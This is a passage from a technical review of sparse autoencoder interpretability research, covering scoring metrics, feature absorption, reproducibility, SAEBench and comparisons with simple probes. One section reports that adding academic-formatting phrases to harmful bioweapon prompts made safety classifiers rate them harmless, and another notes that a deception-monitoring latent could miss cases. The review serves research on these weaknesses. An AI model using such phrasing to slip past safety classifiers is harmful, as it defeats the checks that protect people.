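frequency-weighted mean = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ = (0.99 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2) / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 0.26

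The frequencies sum to L0, so about 11 latents are active on an average token. One of these has a good description and ten have poor ones. Someone using this SAE to read the model's state would find most of it hard to understand, despite the score of 0.893.

Smith and colleagues described a more extreme hypothetical case, in which most of an SAE's latents each detect a specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction. The unweighted average of the latents' interpretability scores would be excellent even though the SAE would have explained almost nothing.

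The team then compared real SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B. Unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though TopK and Gated SAEs were slightly ahead. Frequency-weighted averages mostly fell as L0 rose, and Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. These results are relevant to the earlier JumpReLU study, which found more latents that fire very often in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, but no clear difference in human ratings. Those ratings used a uniform sample of latents, so the frequent ones hardly counted.

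The researchers also tried to remove such latents. An ordinary L0 penalty is the same for two latents active on 5% of tokens each as for a pair active on 9.9% and 0.1%, because both pairs add up to 10%. They added a term based on the squares of the frequencies, which is almost twice as large for the uneven pair. This largely eliminated the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse, and the frequency-weighted score tended to improve. The researchers weren't sure that the SAEs were better, though. Some frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has worked out how to interpret, and the new penalty may just split an uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones.

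Frequency weighting also has a weakness, because a latent for a rare but dangerous subject would barely affect the weighted average, however badly it was described. Smith and colleagues recommended reporting both averages, which seems right, though neither measures how much a latent affects the model's behaviour.

Both averages also leave out latents that activate too rarely to score. When Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents per layer over 10 million tokens, 15% of the latents never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated, so the choice of text partly determines which latents the averages cover.

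### SAEs trained on random transformers

If autointerp scores show that an SAE has found what a model learned, they ought to be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study first appeared in January 2025. The team trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models and on three randomised versions:

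- the model's actual starting weights, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters and leaves the model

They also included a control that should be impossible to interpret. It used the trained model but replaced each input token's vector with fresh random noise, so the same word was represented differently every time it appeared.

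For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. The researchers reported the AUROC, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was often similar too. (Loss recovered is no use here, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without an SAE.)

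The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. This may help explain why the result differs from that of Bricken and colleagues, whose autointerp scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Random models do contain structure that an SAE can find. For example, the word "papers" enters a random model as the same vector each time, and the layers above don't erase that regularity. In Heap and colleagues' simple version of the argument, an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, and multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but the sparse code z stays the same, so an SAE can still recover it. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes seemed to make data even sparser. Heap and colleagues left open which effect explains the results on language models.

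One latent from an untrained Pythia model was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". A description that names the word will predict such a latent's activity very well, and the resulting high score is accurate but is not evidence of anything the model learned.

The team measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, to look for a difference that the scores had not captured. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t, the entropy is −Σ pₜ ln pₜ. It is 0 for a latent active on a single token and about 2.1 for one spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and good descriptions. In randomised models, entropy stayed low, and the latents with more varied activity tended to have worse descriptions. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since the control had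 the highest entropy of all, but combining it with the autointerp score identified latents that only the trained models had.

The revised paper's conclusion is narrower than its title might suggest. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. They call the common metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend routine comparison with randomised models. (Randomising the language model is also a different test from randomising parts of the SAE, which is the approach of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.)

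A high autointerp score shows that a latent responds to a regular pattern and that the description captures the pattern well enough to predict the latent's activity on similar text. This may be enough for some purposes, such as sorting a dataset. Showing that the model learned the pattern in training, or that it uses the pattern, requires other evidence.

### A medical-imaging control

Performance on a task is one source of such evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained 32 SAEs for each model and another 32 for a version of the medical model BiomedParse with random weights.

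| | BiomedParse | Random-weight BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.890–0.941 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.038–0.202 |

The monosemanticity score is higher when the images that most activate a latent show the same few organs. The best random-weight SAEs reconstructed their activations about as well as SAEs trained on the real model. But classifiers that used the random-weight SAEs' latents to identify anatomy reached an AUROC of only 0.606–0.651, compared with 0.907 for classifiers using BiomedParse's original activations. The best SAE for the trained model kept 90.2% of the original activations' performance.

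The downstream task therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one when reconstruction didn't. This makes it a useful check, but the SAEs' own result was modest, since the original activations still gave better classifiers. The monosemanticity score separated the networks less clearly. Wesp and colleagues say the random baseline fell well below both trained models, but the worst BiomedParse SAEs scored no higher than the worst SAEs from the random network.

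The researchers also had a language model match descriptions to images, choosing among five candidates for each latent. For BiomedParse, it ranked the right description first for 70 of the 100 latents tested, compared with about 20 expected by chance. They didn't run this test on the random-weight control, arguing that it lacked semantic structure. The study therefore can't show whether the control would have misled a language-model judge, as happened in the Pythia experiments.

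### Scoring without a written description

An autointerp score depends on the explainer as well as the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), also at EleutherAI, tried to remove this dependence in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They counted a latent as interpretable if a person could intuitively tell when it would be active, even if the pattern was hard to summarise in words.

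The main test is **intruder detection**. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent at a similar strength, and has to find the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, human accuracy averaged 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. Accuracy was over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

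A second method, **example embedding scoring**, uses a small model instead of a large language model. The small model turns each passage into a vector, and the score depends on whether passages that activate the latent are closer to each other than to those that don't. The method is fast, but most of its results were close to chance, probably because the small model gives too little weight to the token that activates the latent.

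EleutherAI compared its scores with human judgements in both studies. In the 2024 study, people rated how well descriptions of 81 latents fitted the text. In the 2025 study, human participants did the intruder test themselves.

| Correlation with | Human ratings of descriptions (2024) | Human intruder accuracy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model intruder detection | not tested | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
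| Simulation | 0.60 | not tested |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | not tested | 0.48 |

The 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is encouraging, but it has an advantage over the other figures in its column because Claude and the humans did the same task. The human judges were also the researchers themselves. Claude generally did worse than they did, which is some reassurance that it wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. A latent that is active only on "papers" would probably still score highly on intruder detection, so the method doesn't solve the problem of random transformers.

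Later work suggests that the description may not be the main source of noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the body of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer, or the wording of the description. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that a latent always gets the same score, and a value around 0 means that its score on one run doesn't help predict its score on the next.

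With detection, agreement between latents' scores was 0.75 on Pythia-160M and 0.85 on the larger Apertus-8B when only the explainer changed. It was only 0.18 and 0.07 between different sets of passages drawn from the same text. With simulation, agreement between draws was slightly below zero on both models. A researcher who picked the ten best-scoring latents on one draw would get a largely different ten on the next.

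Fuzzing did badly on every comparison, even when only the wording of the description changed, although it was the conventional score that agreed best with people in EleutherAI's studies. The two groups used different models and procedures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make fuzzing hard to recommend on its own.

Average scores were steadier, with mean detection scores on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. Averaging over enough latents removes much of the noise from random draws, but not a shift caused by different text or a different explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did, on every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. Comparing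 autointerp scores from different papers is therefore risky unless they used the same procedure.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability metrics for vision SAEs did not correlate with each other or with a caption-based autointerp score. In a user study, the caption-based score reflected how good people thought the explanations were.

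## Defects that the scores did not show, 2024–2026

An SAE's reconstruction, sparsity and autointerp scores can all improve while its latents represent the model's concepts less reliably. By early 2025, researchers had documented four such faults: broad concepts split into narrow ones, broad latents failed to activate on some inputs that fit their concept, retraining an SAE produced different latents, and some reconstruction error seemed likely to remain however large the SAE.

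### Feature splitting

When researchers give an SAE more latents, a single latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting in 2023. Sparsity encourages it because the SAE can then represent a comma with one active latent instead of two.

A sparse autoencoder may have easily interpreted latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model represents punctuation as one concept. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out that the direction for punctuation then survives only as part of the directions for the narrower latents.

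In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a mild defect in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One SAE had separate latents for tokens starting with a capital L and tokens starting with a small l. This does little harm, since a person can easily find both.

The researchers counted such splits by training k-sparse probes to recognise a token's first letter and checking whether adding one more latent clearly raised the probe's F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that are detected). Splitting was more common in SAEs with a lower L0. In a later test by Bussmann and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 split each letter across three latents on average.

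Because of splitting, the number of latents also overstates how many concepts an SAE has found. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

### Feature absorption

When a feature splits, the resulting latents together still cover the whole concept. In feature absorption, a general latent remains but no longer activates on certain cases, because a more specific latent activates on them instead. For example, an SAE might have a latent for "starts with L" that activates on almost every such token except "lion", which has its own latent.

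The sparsity penalty favours this. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a is the direction for "starts with L" and b is the direction for "lion". "Lion" starts with L, so its activation is a + b. The activation of "lamp", which has no latent of its own in this example, is a.

| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "L" latent | a | a |
| Direction of the "lion" latent | b | a + b |
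| Strengths on "lamp" (L, lion) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "lion" (L, lion) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction of "lion" | a + b | a + b |
| Sum of strengths on "lion" | 2 | 1 |

The encoder can produce the absorbed version by using a − b to calculate the strength of the "L" latent, which gives 1 on "lamp" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion". Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower penalty. If training fixes the length of every direction at one, the "lion" latent needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. In a TopK SAE, absorption allows another latent to be active instead of the "L" latent.

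Chanin and colleagues proved that partial absorption pays too. Let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Then the expected penalty from the two latents is

p(lion) × (2 − δ) + p(other words starting with L)

which falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. An SAE with this fault therefore does better on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier than one without it.

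They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature did not activate whenever the specific feature was present, as in the table.

A Gemma Scope SAE shows the same thing in a real model. One of its latents appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". Another latent, which is active on variants of "short", points slightly in the "starts with S" direction, and it activates strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the first latent normally would.

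Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent by prompting it for the first letter of "short". Deleting this latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than deleting any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs that were sparser or had more latents. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40.

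Autointerp is unlikely to reveal that the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", because a test on a handful of random passages may well not include that word. The latent for "short", meanwhile, gets a clear and mostly accurate description.

All the measurements concern spelling, which researchers chose because they know every word's first letter. However, the argument about the sparsity penalty applies whenever one concept implies another. A latent for deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception, and someone using it as a monitor wouldn't know which kind.

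### Different latents from different starting weights

SAE training starts from random weights, but if SAEs found a model's true features, the choice of those weights shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same part of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights.

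An SAE's latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

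In one comparison, two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. In another, on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents, they shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents that were not shared between training runs tended to have lower autointerp scores, but some were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

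Earlier studies had found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU and Gated SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. TopK had a better sparsity-reconstruction frontier than ReLU, so on this evidence a better frontier came with less reproducible latents. The overlap also fell when SAEs had more latents and rose with longer training.

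This complicates any plan to list all of a model's features and check each for danger. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as one useful way of dividing up activation space. On this view, SAEs still have many uses, but researchers can no longer claim that they find every feature.

### Error that remains as SAEs grow

Larger SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, so one might expect the error to approach zero eventually. Gao and colleagues found that a formula with a constant term fitted their results best:

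error = c + a × (number of latents)^(−b)

As the number of latents grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the error approaches c. They speculated that activations have a dense part, perhaps resembling random noise, that no sparse set of latents can capture.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the SAEs were missing. They looked for a matrix B that could predict the error from the original activation:

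x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They called the part of the error that B predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. B accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, nonlinear error made up a roughly constant share of the activations' variance at a given L0, even across SAEs whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude. Allowing more latents to be active reduced this share.

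When the researchers trained a new SAE on each kind of error, the one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its input less accurately and had less interpretable latents. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer features that still lack a latent. But it did damage the model's predictions, in proportion to its size.

The claim that the error will never vanish is extrapolated from existing SAEs, and a different encoder might do better. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced nonlinear error somewhat. But explained variance alone can't show whether an SAE that scores 80% would recover the missing 20% with more latents.

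### SAEBench

SAEBench came out in beta in December 2024 and as a paper the following March. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, argued that most work on SAEs was still judging progress by reconstruction at a given sparsity, which could hide problems such as absorption. They had no single better measure to offer, so they combined eight:

- Loss recovered is the usual check on how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions.
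- The autointerp score comes from a version of the detection test, with 14 passages per latent, ten of them drawn at random.
- Sparse probing uses 35 tasks, such as identifying professions, sentiment and programming languages, and usually allows the classifier only one latent.
- The absorption test estimates how much of the "first letter" signal comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. Unlike the original test, it also detects partial absorption and works at every layer.
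- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much better a biased classifier does its intended job after researchers delete a few latents linked to the bias.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) rewards an SAE if deleting one category's latents makes that category harder to detect but leaves the others alone.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something without altering others. For example, researchers copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", hoping that the model will place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.
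- The unlearning test suppresses latents that are active on text about dangerous biology. It rewards an SAE if the model gets worse at hazardous biology questions but keeps its other knowledge.

Some of these tasks are closer to practical use than others. A developer might want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, while first-letter absorption matters only as a sign of a wider fault. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to cover a broad range of properties, so they kept several tasks on which simpler methods outperformed SAEs.

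The researchers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order for all of them. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0s from 20 to 1,000.

SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other metrics. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs but had more absorption. As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they generally looked better on loss recovered and autointerp scores, but absorption got worse in every design and SCR got worse in most.

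The old measures were still of some use. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, and they also did worse than all the other designs on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. The designs of 2024 were therefore some real improvement over ReLU, although their order on the frontier was a poor guide to which was best. The preferred L0 depended on the metric, and Karvonen and colleagues recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise.

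The labelled tests cover few concepts, so they examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents. Sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range, which made designs hard to tell apart. Chanin's 2026 audit examined how reliable the metrics were.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The clearest disagreement between the old and new measures involved Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues designed them to keep general latents intact as an SAE grows. Their main version has 65,536 latents, but training also requires the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation on their own, as well as the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

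loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the five values of m

The first group contributes to all five reconstructions, so training pushes it to learn concepts that are useful across many tokens, while later groups can learn more specialised ones.

The "lion" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "L" latent is in the first group and the "lion" latent is in a later one. If the "L" latent is inactive on "lion", the first group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is ‖a + b‖² = 2. If the "L" latent is active, the first group reconstructs a, and the error falls to ‖b‖² = 1. Absorption therefore increases the first group's error, even though the full SAE can reconstruct the word perfectly either way. This increase outweighs the gain in sparsity unless the pressure for sparsity is very strong.

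On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than the BatchTopK SAEs, as expected if some of BatchTopK's advantage came from absorption. Their autointerp scores were about the same.

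In the SAEBench comparison, Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs on the frontier at L0s below 100. But in the usual range of L0s, it had the best scores on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. It was also the only design whose ability to separate concepts generally improved as it grew.

Matryoshka SAEs were built to fix absorption, so the absorption result is by itself weak evidence that they are better. Their gains on SCR, TPP and RAVEL are more persuasive. However, the advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller Pythia model, and at L0s above 200 Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the alternatives. They also took about 50% longer to train.

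Bussmann and colleagues took the results as a sign that faults people had thought fundamental might have simple remedies. Nesting is only a partial remedy, however. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that latents in the same group can still be redundant or combine several concepts. Nesting also does not ensure that separate training runs produce the same latents.

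### A theory of stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that splitting and instability don't rule out a true set of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of fixed directions, with at most K features, which they call atoms, active at a time. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the active atoms to be worked out from the activation.

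If the atoms occur in enough different combinations, they are the only efficient description of the data. Peng and colleagues proved that any smaller set of directions that still describes every activation exactly needs at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than there are atoms. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, says that a small SAE should still find the most common atoms, and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. This requires the SAE to be close to the best possible for its size and to have the right number of active latents. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. An SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover atom i if

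pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where C is a constant. In other words, the atom has to be common compared with all the atoms too rare to get a latent.

If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i² and C is 1, the guarantee covers only about the 64 most common atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered many more atoms than guaranteed.

The theory makes three predictions:

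1. Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.
3. A sufficiently large SAE should have latents for both general concepts and their special cases.

The third prediction, that splitting happens at intermediate sizes and goes away as the SAE grows, conflicts most directly with the work on splitting and absorption. For example, an SAE with one latent for pets would learn "pet". With two, it would learn "pet dog" and "pet cat", and no latent would represent the general concept. With three, it could learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

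Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of the five larger ones, at the same similarity threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used.

A test of the second prediction compared SAEs trained on five datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair. At most 15% matched with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation. Shared content in the datasets is therefore unlikely to fully explain the matches between SAEs.

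For the third, they looked for latents matching word prefixes, places and biological species at several levels of generality. On average, the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents did best at every level. The latent for words starting with "a" closely followed the predicted pattern. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words that activated this latent.

| Number of latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
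|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the smallest SAEs in this experiment could use only 32 active latents per text, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from forcing SAEs to be too sparse. Chanin and colleagues also attributed the problem to sparsity, but they were less hopeful about fixing it, having concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wouldn't be enough.

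The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions. In the "lion" example, absorption works because "lion" and "starts with L" always have the same strength. If the activation were a + 2b, the absorbed "lion" latent, whose direction is a + b, would need a strength of 2 and would add too much of a. The "L" latent would need a strength of −1 to correct this, but strengths can't be negative.

Peng and colleagues assume that specific features can be stronger than general ones, which rules out perfect absorption. Their SAEs are also allowed a fixed number of active latents, so using fewer has no benefit. But Chanin and colleagues' experiments on artificial data suggest that absorption in real SAEs might not need to be perfect. When they varied the general feature's strength slightly, its latent still activated much too weakly whenever the specific feature was present.

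An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas the SAEs in the earlier studies worked on activations for individual tokens inside a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next. So far, SAEBench's results on Gemma 2 2B show the opposite trend, with absorption worsening as SAEs grow to 65,000 latents. Those SAEs may have been too small or too sparse for the general latents to return, but nobody has shown that these latents return in larger or less sparse SAEs.

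### Similar scores without the same features

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues also studied reproducibility, by varying the amount of training data. They trained four SAE designs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and compared the results with SAEs trained on 500 million.

Many of the SAEBench scores barely depended on the amount of training data. Loss recovered was only modestly lower with 5 million tokens and usually very close to the reference with 25 million. TPP hardly changed. Autointerp, absorption and RAVEL scores rose or fell with no consistent pattern, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes beat the reference.

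In one ReLU SAE, for example, cutting the data from 500 million tokens to 5 million lowered the autointerp score only from 0.712 to 0.703, while RAVEL rose from 0.641 to 0.657. Sparse probing fell further, from 0.805 to 0.756. (This SAE had an L0 of about 1,300, well above the usual range.)

The latents changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues matched them with those of the 500-million-token reference SAE using Paulo and Belrose's method. In the table, "same partner" means that a latent's encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same latent in the reference SAE. "Close match" means that both directions also had a similarity of at least 0.7. The figures are for Gemma 2 2B.

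| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, close match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Having the same partner doesn't mean much by itself. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from the 5-million-token SAE was active on words about cancer and medical research, while its partner was active on mathematical expressions and code.

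A shortage of data may not fully explain the low rates of close matches, since Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on identical data shared only 30% to 42% of their latents. But the rise in close matches from 2% to 29% shows that more data made the latents more reproducible, while most of the scores improved little or not at all.

The choice of data could also improve one score while worsening another. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as different from each other as possible, autointerp scores were higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

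These findings are compatible with the atomic theory. If a model has a stable set of features, SAEs should move closer to it as they are trained on more data, which is what the matching figures suggest. However, Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features only under certain conditions. These conditions include that the training objective has a single best set of features and that training finds it. The atomic theory gives reasons to expect the first condition, but only if activations are sparse sums of atoms.

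Unstable latents may also matter less than their number suggests. Ghosh and colleagues cite a June 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that latents which change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also fall within small groups of directions that do reappear. Different SAEs may therefore divide the same regions of activation space differently. That would be reassuring for someone who uses the whole SAE, but less so for someone who relies on a single latent. Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing reproducibility directly whenever individual latents are studied.

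## Comparisons with simple baselines, 2024–2025

If an SAE's scores can hold steady while its latents change, they are a poor guide to its usefulness. Comparing it with a simpler method on the same task is a more direct test. Five studies published between October 2024 and February 2025 made such comparisons for detecting concepts, steering models or removing knowledge. The simpler methods usually did as well or better, though later work on steering has narrowed the gap.

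### Detecting prompts about biological weapons

Of the five comparisons, the most favourable to SAEs came from Anthropic in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, some using a model's raw activations and others using SAE latents. They trained on synthetic prompts, tested on several other synthetic sets and one "human" set, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

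A prompt has many tokens, so a classifier needs a way to combine them. The team tried using only the last token, and max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, SAE classifiers did about as well as classifiers using raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better, but slightly worse on the human set. The results were similar in an 18-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team suspected that max-pooling led to overfitting, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

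The SAE's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar formats. When the team converted one synthetic dataset into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The team had trained this SAE on data weighted heavily towards biology.

Because its latents were readable, the SAE classifier also exposed a flaw in the training data, a benefit that its accuracy didn't reflect. One latent was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. The team added phrases of this kind to 300 harmful prompts to make 900 altered prompts, and both types of classifier rated almost all 900 harmless. Phrases chosen by inspecting the raw-activation classifier, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were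 far less effective.

A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents or the raw activations, which casts some doubt on the idea that the SAE had isolated the relevant concepts. The team suggested, but didn't investigate, that shrinkage leaves a trace of each latent in the error. They concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most.

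### Does an SAE improve the toolkit?

Anthropic's study covered a single subject. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

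The SAE probes were k-sparse probes, with k set to 16 or 128. Each used the k latents at a prompt's last token whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples. The baselines used the raw activation at the same token. They were ordinary logistic regression (the standard linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

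There was good reason to expect SAEs to improve probing. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe restricted to latents can learn fewer wrong directions than one that can use any direction in activation space. This advantage should be greatest when the training data is scarce or flawed.

A researcher who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods already available. The practitioner has to choose a method using validation data, which is separate from the final test data. The gain is then

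gain = test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method chosen without them

where AUC is the same measure as AUROC. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner with access to the SAE probe picks it and ends up 0.02 worse off.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways.

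| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
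| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with test prompts translated or otherwise altered | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

Validation data predicts test performance poorly under label noise and distribution shift, so the researchers compared two fixed methods in those settings. The toolkit procedure might be slightly unfair to SAEs, because including several SAE probes increases the chance of picking one that has overfitted. But SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression in direct comparisons.

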